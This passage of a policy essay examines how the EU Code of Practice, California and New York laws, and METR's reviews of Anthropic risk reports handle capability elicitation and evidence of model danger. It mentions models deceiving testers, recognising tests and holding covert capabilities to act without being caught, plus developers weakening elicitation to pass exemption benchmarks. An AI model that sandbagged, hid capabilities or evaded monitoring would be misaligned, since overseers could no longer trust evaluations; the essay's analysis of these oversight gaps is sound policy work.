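The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with dangerous capabilities, including the standard for elicitation in Appendix 3.2. Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of models deceiving their testers. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the tools and scaffolds that the developers expect the model to be used with.

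Other parts of the chapter cover much of the rest of the inability argument. Test results must be a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers must also add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They must tell the AI Office what margins they used and which foreseeable conditions would undermine their conclusion.

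The Code doesn't give a number for how much elicitation is enough. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, so a scaffold that meets the standard this year may fall short next year. That flexibility is sensible, but it means a developer can't simply prove that it has met Appendix 3.2. A circuit can check that a run used 50 million tokens, but an expert has to judge whether that was enough, and Google DeepMind considered the right amount of elicitation still unsettled in 2025.

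The Code lets a developer skip independent external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. A developer could meet this condition by eliciting the new model's capabilities less thoroughly.

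Proved scores could show that both models ran under the same committed procedure, which would prevent the simplest form of this trick. The comparison could still be unfair, because newer models tend to gain more from long runs, and a short test may miss a difference that a longer one would show. The Code also requires a wide enough margin for measurement error and no known differences between the models that are likely to increase the risk materially.

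The AI Office receives much more information than the public. Developers must give it a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report includes the test results, an account of how the developer elicited the model, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a tool crashed in 20% of attempts, five samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one crash. The AI Office can ask for more samples. A developer that has committed to all its transcripts could let the AI Office pick the samples, so that nobody has to trust the developer's claim that they are random.

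The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An outside researcher may therefore know little more than that a model scored low, while the AI Office can examine why.

The AI Office may not have enough people to do so. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of this chapter recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff.

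The Code also limits how long a developer can rely on an old result. Developers must update their reports if further training, new tools or larger computing budgets materially change a model's capabilities, or if evaluation methods improve so much that the earlier assessment looks inaccurate. They must generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

### California and New York

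American state laws are less specific. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They must also summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The Act doesn't set a standard for elicitation, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025.

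California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A proof could help a developer show that it reported its score truthfully, but it wouldn't show whether the developer misled readers by presenting a weakly elicited score as evidence that its model was unable to do harm.

### What reviewers have concluded

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show how much an outsider's conclusions can depend on access. They don't involve proved scores, but they raise the same problem of judging a developer's evidence when much of it is confidential.

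METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR saw some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the danger that models might act against their developer's wishes. Its first claim on this subject is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being caught. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

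In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the models are unable to do, so under-elicitation would directly weaken it. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

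They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but even that included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It used a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator should keep those two conclusions separate, because a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk remains low for other reasons, and an early warning threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it.

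Readers outside METR can't fully check how it reached these views. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders are in a similar position when a developer commits to secret prompts and a regulator reports only whether the elicitation was strong.

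With proofs, those readers could be sure that the reviewer had received genuine test results, but not that the reviewer had interpreted them correctly. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.
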